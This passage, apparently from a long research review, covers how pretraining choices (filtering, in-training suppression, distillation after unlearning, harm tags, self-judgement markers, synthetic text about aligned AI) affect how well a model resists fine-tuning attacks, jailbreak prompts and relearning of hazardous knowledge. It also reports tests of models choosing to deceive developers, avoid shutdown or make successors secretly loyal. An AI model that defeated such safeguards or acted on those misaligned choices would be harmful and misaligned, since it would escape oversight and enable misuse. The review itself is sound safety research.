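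Gradient masking preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, but it was no more durable and needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Its lower general performance for the same amount of computing may also explain some of its durability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a narrowly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its performance on other subjects, the two recovered the targeted knowledge at about the same rate.

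Roland and colleagues extended the idea by adding a separate removable module for each of four subjects. They scored how much each model still knew about the subjects it was supposed to lack, where 1 is the level of a model trained on everything. When half the training data had no labels, filtering scored 0.85 and removable modules scored 0.60. With complete labels, the two were about equally effective. Removable modules also give the developer several models from one training run, such as a full version for approved laboratories and a restricted one for everyone else. In the same study, fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

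### Distillation after unlearning

Removing knowledge after pretraining can be more durable if it includes training a new model from random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed why by training two student models until their outputs almost matched a teacher model's. The teacher was a small model that had never seen the unwanted material, which was Korean text in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. One student started from a model that had learned the material, and the other started from random weights.

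During fine-tuning, the student that had once learned the material recovered it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The two students' outputs were nearly the same, so the difference came from what their weights retained. If an unlearning method changes only a model's behavior, its effect is therefore unlikely to last, even if the model behaves exactly as if it had never learned the material.

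A developer who needs to remove knowledge has no such teacher, so Lee and colleagues made one by suppressing the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method. They then trained a fresh student on the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned the useful skills but little of the suppressed knowledge. In some cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

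Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α gave more resistance but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

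Unlearning followed by distillation falls between the two approaches. It starts from a finished model, as a hardening stage does, but at full strength it adds more than half the compute used for pretraining. The extra compute would be smaller for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, reducing every weight by 25% and repairing the model with data equal to 0.015% of its original training set. The model relearned the hazardous WMDP material more slowly, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, which is plausible but untested.

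### Does the result hold outside text?

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as text models predict words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins.

Filtering again had a greater effect on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

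Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 × 10^18 operations and cost just under $80. Pretraining on 315 billion tokens would have taken about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed at most about 0.4% as many. A filter therefore gives little protection when the missing data are public and easy to collect. Maiwald and colleagues didn't test unlearning, so their results can't show whether filtering outlasts it in these models.

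The compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, from under 0.5 × 10^18 operations at 150 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery also rose, and note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that it fell. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the falling share could still be a growing number of tokens.

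In their study, training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap on viral ones, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed well ahead. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning with general Wikipedia text, which is much further from the missing subject, so a filtered language model might regain more of the missing knowledge after harmless training in a neighbouring field.

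### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject in pretraining can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy with the right passage. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that passage. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage, which is one reason to combine it with filtering, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

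This is a serious limitation now that models routinely search the web. It matters less when the attacker could simply read the passage, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, than when the hard part is finding, combining and applying many sources. WMDP's questions mostly test whether a model knows facts, so they are a poor measure of how much it helps with that work.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because few documents contain that knowledge, and that it fails for toxic language or compliance with harmful requests because neither depends on special facts. The suppression method in *DETER* also targets a model's knowledge. A developer who wants a model to *behave* safely after further training has to teach it that behaviour and can't rely on leaving out data.

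## Can safe behaviour be taught in pretraining so that it survives later training?

Safe behaviour taught in pretraining can survive harmless fine-tuning, but there is no good evidence that it survives a fine-tuning attack on an open-weight model. The most effective methods also require matching post-training or a special way of generating text. Simply removing harmful text from the pretraining data doesn't reliably improve a model's behaviour, and in some experiments it made the behaviour worse.

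### Marking good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to let a model learn from unpleasant text without imitating it. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and used software to score each sentence or line of code. In separate experiments, they penalized offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide.

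The best overall of the five methods they compared was conditional training, which puts a marker before each sentence. The model learns to predict the whole marked sequence by maximizing

log π(*c*_1, *x*_1, *c*_2, *x*_2, …, *c*_*n*, *x*_*n*)

where *x*_*i* is a sentence, and *c*_*i* is a "good" marker if the sentence's score reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker otherwise. If a forum post has a polite sentence followed by an insult, the model learns to expect politeness after the good marker and insults after the bad one. In use, the developer starts the output with the good marker. This cut the average toxicity of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of ability. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but it cost more capability than any other method in two of the three experiments.

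Korbak and colleagues then took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and added the feedback only for the rest of the run. In the personal information experiment, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. They also had another language model search for prompts that produced personal information. The model trained with markers throughout did as badly after ten rounds of this search as a model given feedback only late in training did after one. But every model's score kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off.

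Models trained with the markers for longer also saw more of them, so these results don't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more feedback. The results also don't show that the behaviour lasts, because Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary language tasks to check their abilities but didn't check whether they became more offensive.

### Safety Pretraining

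Maini and colleagues did test what happens after further training. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, called SafeLM, on web pages that they had rated for harm from 0 to 5. They treated the pages differently according to the rating:

- Pages rated 0 stayed as they were.
- For pages rated 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that put the harmful content in context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.
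- Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. Maini and colleagues also turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a harm tag at random points in unsafe text, so that the tags made up 5% of its length. The model learns to give the tag a higher probability near harmful content, and that probability works as a warning signal. As the model generates text, their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the harm tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. Suppose four continuations have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most natural, and then picks the more likely of the other two.

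After pretraining, every model went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included refusals and jailbreak prompts. Attack success rates then looked similar and close to zero, regardless of how the models were pretrained. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
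|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The changes to the text roughly halved the damage from harmless fine-tuning, which is an advantage over safety training done only at the end. When Maini and colleagues introduced the harm tag during instruction tuning instead of pretraining, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%. The 8.4% result is less relevant to open-weight models because anyone who runs the model can turn SafeBeam off.

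Hostile fine-tuning is much harder to resist. Li, Tang and colleagues, who were developing a rival method, fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests and answers. Its attack success rate rose above 75%, as did that of an ordinary model with standard safety training. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's rate, but it was still above 60%. Work presented at ICML 2026 found that a safety-pretrained model also remained vulnerable to tampering that needs no training.

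### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Maini and colleagues' strangest result is the 43.8% for the model trained only on the safest pages. Filtering should have made the model safer, but it came out slightly less safe, by five points. They attribute this to the model never seeing unsafe content, which gave it no chance to learn how to respond to it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a constant amount of cleaned web text, about 20 billion tokens. To this they added text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, raising its share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. The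 scores below run from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic at first than the clean model, but much easier to correct. Weak steering is probably the fairest comparison, because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO or steering, and steering worked less well once 4chan's share of the training data went above 10%.

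Li, Chen and colleagues think the reason lies in how a network stores concepts. It represents many features as directions in its activation space, and when there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They measure the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_*i* = max |*v*_*i* · *v*_*j*|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless feature. Shifting the activations by one unit along the toxicity direction then also shifts them by 0.8 along the harmless one. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is half as large.

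In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, features rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare features reduced the difference. The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is less direct. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from individual attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average when a quarter of the models' training data came from 4chan. But more of the heads gave highly accurate classifiers, and steering uses only the best heads.

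These results show how easily developers can change a model after pretraining, but not how long the change lasts. A clear internal representation of toxicity could also help attackers, since the same direction that lets developers suppress toxic text might let attackers bring it back. Without steering, optimized prompts succeeded about equally often against the two models (80% and 82%). With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 successes on 200 prompts, which could easily be chance.

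### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept hazardous biology out of a model fairly durably, but filtering worked much less well when they tested it as a defence against bad behaviour. They used two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on harmful answers for about 1,200 steps and, separately, tried prompts containing several examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

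The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was substantially more vulnerable to the prompts. Circuit breaking worked well in the same experiments, though it had failed quickly when the same team used it to suppress biology knowledge. The retest tested only filtering, without the full set of rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, so its result is consistent with Maini and colleagues' finding that removing text isn't enough.

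This fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not from acquiring a propensity. Almost every helpful answer in the training data teaches a model to comply. A model that has learned to answer questions about cooking and car repair will tend to answer harmful ones too unless training teaches it to treat them differently, and removing harmful dialogues doesn't teach it that.

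This would explain why filtering worked well in one set of experiments and badly in the other. But the evidence for the hypothesis's claim about behaviour comes mostly from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that it holds for much larger ones. The hypothesis also separates the two categories too sharply, because filtering can fail even for facts if the remaining text implies them, as happened in Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial world of drugs and effects.

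### Teaching a model to judge its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues built that world to compare ways of making pretraining safer. It contained 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 effects, and only statements that named a drug as a way to cause harm counted as unsafe. The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model on each of five versions of the text, taught all five models to refuse unsafe requests, and then tried to break the refusals. They published the figures missing from this table only as a chart.

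| Pretraining text | Harmful answers when given the start of a reply | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | – | – |
| Unsafe statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Unsafe statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Unsafe statements removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

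Rewriting did worse than removal, presumably because a warning about a dangerous drug still connects the drug to the harm. The model trained with safety judgements kept its useful knowledge, unlike the model that never read about harmful effects, and mostly declined to use that knowledge for harm.

This last method is called Safety Reflection Pretraining. For real text, it works as follows:

1. Divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words, without splitting sentences where possible.
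2. Have a small safety classifier judge each passage.
3. Insert the verdict after the passage, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence.
4. After an unsafe verdict, add the marker that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop there.

The example answers used in post-training get the same treatment, with an extra verdict on the user's request at the start. The model therefore learns to write a short verdict every few sentences and to stop if the verdict is bad. SafeLM's harm tags are placed at random, so they can come before or after the text they warn about. In this method, each verdict refers to the passage just before it, and the model can act on it without a special decoding method.

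The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Li, Tang and colleagues added the judgements during pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The two columns for optimized prompts use different sets of requests.

| Judgements added in | Start of a harmful reply supplied | Optimized prompts, DirectHarm4 | Optimized prompts, AdvBench |
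|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adding judgements only in pretraining didn't help, and made one result much worse. Adding them only in post-training achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement against supplied openings. Adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by 40% to 80%. One reason is that it made the model a better judge. The model recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses with judgements in both stages, compared with 80.4% with judgements in post-training only, though it also wrongly flagged slightly more safe ones. Models with judgements only in post-training improved quickly as they grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but they didn't fully catch up with models that had judgements in both stages.

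Pretraining also helped self-checking survive hostile fine-tuning. Models that learned to check themselves only in post-training kept doing so after harmless fine-tuning, but soon stopped when fine-tuned on harmful answers. For models trained on judgements in both pretraining and post-training, the attack success rate was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after hostile fine-tuning.

Those two figures depend on a provider who controls both the fine-tuning and the model's use afterwards. The provider mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data, and starts every reply with the marker that opens a safety judgement, which prompts the model to make one. When Li, Tang and colleagues removed both measures, the rates rose to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after hostile fine-tuning. The second rate is no better than for models without the method. They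 acknowledge that robustness in open-weight models remains unsolved, and adding a short written reason to each judgement didn't solve it.

Safety Reflection Pretraining is therefore a defence for fine-tuning services, which also have simpler options. A provider with this much control could run the safety classifier directly on the model's answers, and customers couldn't weaken that classifier through fine-tuning. Neither baseline in the main experiment does this. Building the checks into the model might still be worthwhile if they catch things the classifier misses, but the model learned its judgements from that classifier.

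### Text about well-behaved AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* instead tests whether a model acts against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, much of it about AI systems that turn on people. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that the assistant will behave badly. To test this, the researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

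Some models were trained on about 1% extra data, made up of synthetic documents such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories. In one version of these documents, AI systems resisted a tempting chance to misbehave, and in the other they took it. The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and asked them 2,671 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question was whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. For the results after post-training, the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

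| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only in midtraining | 67% | 42% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and a round of DPO. It also extended to 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. On those questions, the rates after post-training were 7% and 31%. This is fairly strong evidence that pretraining can affect a model's choices in a way that ordinary post-training doesn't erase.

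Surprisingly, misaligned examples also helped. A model trained on them throughout pretraining gave more misaligned answers than the ordinary model at first, but fewer after post-training. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misalignment had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on misaligned examples at the same rate. Misaligned examples added only in midtraining had the expected bad effect. Each model was also trained only once, so chance may explain some of the surprising results.

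The strongest published criticism is that the synthetic documents were too close to the test. For each of 2,671 of the test questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 aligned documents describing AI systems in similar situations. The other questions had no matching documents, but they had the same format and were written by the same language model, from a textbook on similar subjects. Fiction with kind and reliable AI characters had a much weaker effect. The researchers accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference, although the stories also contained less information about how an AI system should behave.

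The comparison with post-training is also uneven, because the pretraining documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, whereas the post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training on the same situations might have closed much of the gap. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size, gave 8% misaligned answers under the same prompt without these documents, slightly below the 9% from the model trained on aligned examples. Olmo 2 was more capable and had different post-training, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that ordinary methods can achieve a rate as low as 9%.

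To test whether the behaviour lasts, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment stayed at about the same level in every model. The model trained on aligned examples kept its advantage, but the ordinary model also kept the safety it had gained in post-training, so the test gives no evidence that alignment learned in pretraining is more durable. An earlier version of the study used less synthetic text and only about 120 million tokens of fine-tuning. In that version, the ordinary model returned to its misalignment rate from before post-training, while the model trained on aligned examples improved. The later version found no such drift towards pretraining behaviour, which also counts against the elasticity theory as a general rule.

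The researchers found, however, that aligned examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

Some critics object more fundamentally that stories about AI aren't the main source of the danger. In their view, a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to seek power, whatever it has read, and teaching it to give good answers might hide the early signs of this. The experiment can't settle the question, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters can choose between two written options but can't carry out a long plan. The researchers also say their scores measure what a model is inclined to do, not what it could accomplish.

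## Is it the stage that matters, or the method?

The stage and the method both matter, and starting earlier is not always better. Leaving a subject out of the data works best from the start of pretraining. Training a model against a subject, or teaching it to refuse, has often worked better when it began partway through pretraining. A good method applied after pretraining can recover much of the advantage of an early start, at least when the model is later fine-tuned on harmless data.

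### What a fair test would hold fixed

Most comparisons between early and late safety training change several things at once. SafeLM, for example, was trained on safety data earlier than an ordinary aligned model is, but also on far more of it and on more kinds. Its advantage could come from any of these differences.

A fair test would use the same examples, objective, number of updates and total compute at each stage. It would also bring the models to the same general ability before attacking them, because a weaker model can look safer. The attacker would tune the attack settings for each model separately. Ideally, the test would also repeat the pretraining several times, but hardly anyone can afford that.

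Even then, the test couldn't completely isolate the effect of timing. Learning rates are usually higher in pretraining than afterwards, so the same batch of data changes the weights more. An early intervention is also followed by more ordinary training, which might weaken or strengthen its effect. Researchers can match the learning rates, but they can't remove the later training without also removing the difference in timing.

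*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the text in the last stretch of pretraining and keeps the post-training recipe the same. It measures how much harmless preference training or reinforcement learning weakens the model's refusals.

### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER* comes closer to a fair test than most work on removing knowledge. Like Rathi and Radford, its two researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model. They used a classifier to rank a corpus of educational web pages by medical content, then removed the most medical pages until they had cut 20% of the tokens. Ordinary filtering would stop there, but they also used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples.

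Once every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes a suppression step:

θ ← Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); *c*η_*t*), where L_F(θ) = E[log *p*_θ(*x*_*i* | *x*_<*i*)]

Here θ is the weights, η_*t* is the current learning rate, *c* is a multiplier, and the average runs over tokens *x*_*i* in the negative examples. The optimizer lowers L_F, which makes each medical token less likely and amounts to gradient ascent on the usual next-token loss. With plain gradient descent and *c* = 5 (the value for all but the largest model), a suppression step would be an ordinary training step with the sign reversed and five times the learning rate. The ordinary steps between suppression steps can repair damage to other subjects. Suppression adds about 2% to the compute.

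The attack also came from Rathi and Radford, who fine-tuned the model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
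| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone and 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. Its lead over filtering grew with each increase in model size, even though the researchers used a gentler setting (*c* = 3) for the largest model. However, they pretrained each model only once.

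RMU processed as many medical tokens as suppression did, and the researchers chose the settings that made it most resistant, even allowing somewhat more damage to general text. But RMU differs from suppression in method as well as stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stage.

A control experiment at 521 million parameters is more informative. The researchers applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. Recovery then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression during pretraining. General loss was about the same in both cases.

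This result doesn't clearly favor the earlier stage, because the late version had suppressed much less before the attack. It had raised the loss on PubMed text by 0.47 relative to the unfiltered model, whereas suppression during pretraining had raised it by 11.10. Late gradient ascent probably couldn't go much further without harming the rest of the model, while continued pretraining kept repairing that harm. So the advantage may come from alternating suppression with a lot of ordinary training, which usually happens only in pretraining but could also be done later.

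Strong initial suppression doesn't guarantee durability either. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and in the main experiments the ordinary and suppression steps used separate ones. When the two shared their averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on PubMed text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, yet recovery took about as long (1.62 and 1.66 times as many tokens as filtering). Sharing also raised the loss on biology by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

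The choice of objective mattered too. At the smallest size, the researchers tried six alternatives to gradient ascent. Some pushed the model towards giving every token the same probability, and others trained it to imitate a weaker model. None balanced resistance and general ability as well as gradient ascent did. For example, recovery took 1.42 times as many tokens as it did after filtering when the model was trained to imitate an early checkpoint of itself, and about twice as many with gradient ascent, for a similar loss of general ability.

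Suppression somewhat damaged biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. At 1,030 million parameters, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model. Filtering alone accounts for 0.44 of that, and RMU raised the loss by 1.13. The 0.59 rise makes each token of a correct answer about 55% as likely, on a geometric average. For medical questions, the rise was 4.09, which makes each token less than 2% as likely. The rise for biology was larger in the smallest model, at 1.01, so suppression seems to become more selective as models grow.

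### Starting suppression later

The researchers also varied when suppression began. They kept the number of suppression steps the same by spacing them more closely after a late start, and adjusted *c* to keep the general loss roughly equal. The figures are multiples of the amount of fine-tuning required with filtering alone.

| Parameters | Suppression from the start | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
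|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | Not tested | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size. The closer spacing doesn't explain this, because the same spacing from the beginning gave a multiple of only 2.8 in the smallest model. But an early start did less damage to neighbouring knowledge. At 521 million parameters, it raised the biology loss by 0.70, compared with 1.02 for the late start.

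The researchers suggest that medicine and other subjects still share many internal features early in pretraining, so suppression at that point damages all of them. They also expect early starts to become more attractive as models grow. The biology results support this, since the early start's advantage widened with model size. The resistance results are less convincing because they show little trend. From the smallest model to the largest, starting at 0% achieved 83%, 60% and 85% of the resistance of starting at 60%.

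A further test would be to take a finished model and continue its ordinary pretraining with suppression steps mixed in. This would count as a hardening stage, even if its updates were almost identical to those of a pretraining run that started suppression late. If it worked as well, the mixing would be the important part, and a developer could add it to an existing model.

### Why filtering looks so weak here

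Filtered models substantially resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, whereas filtering withstood only 0.10 million tokens in *DETER*. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The largest *DETER* model trained on 20.6 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The 2.09 million tokens that undid suppression are about 0.01% of its pretraining, and the 0.10 million that undid filtering are about 0.0005%. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 0.055% of their models' 550 billion tokens. Comparing shares instead of totals shrinks the gap between their attack and the one that undid filtering in *DETER* from a factor of 3,000 to about 100, which still needs explaining.

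Much of it comes from the threshold for recovery. The *DETER* attack stops as soon as the model predicts PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model does. That threshold is easy to reach because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, not from research papers. The filtered model also started only 0.21 above it in loss, while RMU started 4.05 above and suppression 8.04.

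How recovery is measured matters at least as much. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, layout and common phrases, without learning much medicine. The researchers checked for this by testing their models on medical questions when each one reached the PubMed threshold. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it afterwards. By this measure, the "recovered" model had regained none of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on questions throughout, so they would not have counted this as a recovery.

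The subjects also differ. Medicine is broad and appears on many kinds of pages, so a model trained on filtered data still learns much that helps with it. Knowledge close to biological weapons is narrower and easier to remove almost completely. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also nearly seven times as large.

The headline ratio is fragile because the threshold is so low. Each update in the attack used 40,960 tokens, so filtering lasted two or three updates and suppression about 51. If filtering had lasted one more update, suppression's advantage would have fallen from a factor of 20 to less than 15. When the researchers continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. In absolute terms, all of these defences take little compute to undo. Fine-tuning a model of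 this size on 2.09 million tokens should take less than a minute on one H100.

Rathi and Radford seem to have got the opposite ranking from *DETER*. They found document filtering 1.5 times as durable as RMU, whereas *DETER*'s RMU model lasted about 1.5 times as long as its filtered one. This is probably because *DETER* applied RMU on top of filtering, so its RMU model had both protections. *DETER* also used a stricter document filter, set to catch 99% of medical documents even though this removed many others. That may be why token filtering beat document filtering by a smaller margin in *DETER* than in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

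### When should safety data enter pretraining?

All of that concerns knowledge. The closest test of timing for behaviour comes from Sam and colleagues, who pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and harm tags from Maini and colleagues' work. The models trained on only safe web pages until they switched to the full safety mixture, which happened after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, followed by one pass through grade-school mathematics problems.

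Under ordinary decoding, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. Among the base models, the one that never switched was the least safe. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from training on general, safe text before the safety material. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it separately.

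The pattern changed with SafeBeam, the decoding method that steers away from harm tags, and starting at 0% was best at all three points. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the tag, and a model that sees tags from the start gets the most training in doing so. A simple classifier could also separate safe from unsafe text most accurately using the activations of these models. However, against prompts optimized with GCG, SafeBeam worked much better with starts at 20% or 60% than at 0%. Without SafeBeam, timing made no noticeable difference to these attacks.

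Sam and colleagues acknowledge a confound: starting earlier also means more safety data. If the mixture stayed the same throughout, the model that started at 0% saw 2.5 times as much safety data as the model that started at 60%. The extra data could therefore account for the entire advantage of an early start under SafeBeam. It can't explain why the 20% and 60% models beat the 0% model under ordinary decoding, since they saw less safety data. That result might be due to chance, because the error bars reflect variation between sampled answers, not between pretraining runs.

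### The same data, earlier or later

Research outside safety has removed this confound. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained small models on web text, post-trained them on a collection of texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In their key experiment, every model saw each music text exactly once, and the models differed only in the fraction λ of those texts they saw during pretraining instead of post-training.

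Moving music data from post-training into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after later training on chemistry. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some of the data in pretraining for durability and some in post-training for immediate performance.

In another experiment, they post-trained every model until it stopped improving. The models whose pretraining included the music then looked no better than the others, but they forgot less of it during the chemistry training. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern with refusals. Testing a model right after alignment can therefore miss the benefit of early exposure completely.

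This is probably the best evidence that timing itself affects how long a skill lasts. But the models had at most 1 billion parameters, and their later training was merely unrelated to music, whereas an attacker trains directly against refusal, which is a much harder test. Feng and colleagues also found that using replay (mixing in some of the earlier data) or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) in post-training reduced later forgetting. Both added to the benefit of early exposure, so the method used in a late stage matters too.

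A developer with only 3 million tokens of safety text would have to repeat it 2,000 times to fill 1% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, and the model might just memorize it. It may be better to save such a small dataset for the end of pretraining or for afterwards.

### Late methods that keep some of the advantage

If the stage were decisive, no late method should come close to safety pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* reports one that does, at least against harmless fine-tuning. The researchers started from SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary counterpart of SafeLM, and trained it after pretraining to imitate SafeLM's predictions. The student model writes a response to a prompt, and at each position *l* the training reduces

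KL(*p*_*l* ‖ *q*_*l*)

where *p*_*l* is the student's distribution over the next token and *q*_*l* is SafeLM's. The student therefore gets corrections on text that it would really write, including text that SafeLM would be unlikely to produce. Instruction data mixed into the same training preserves its general ability. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, with average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks.

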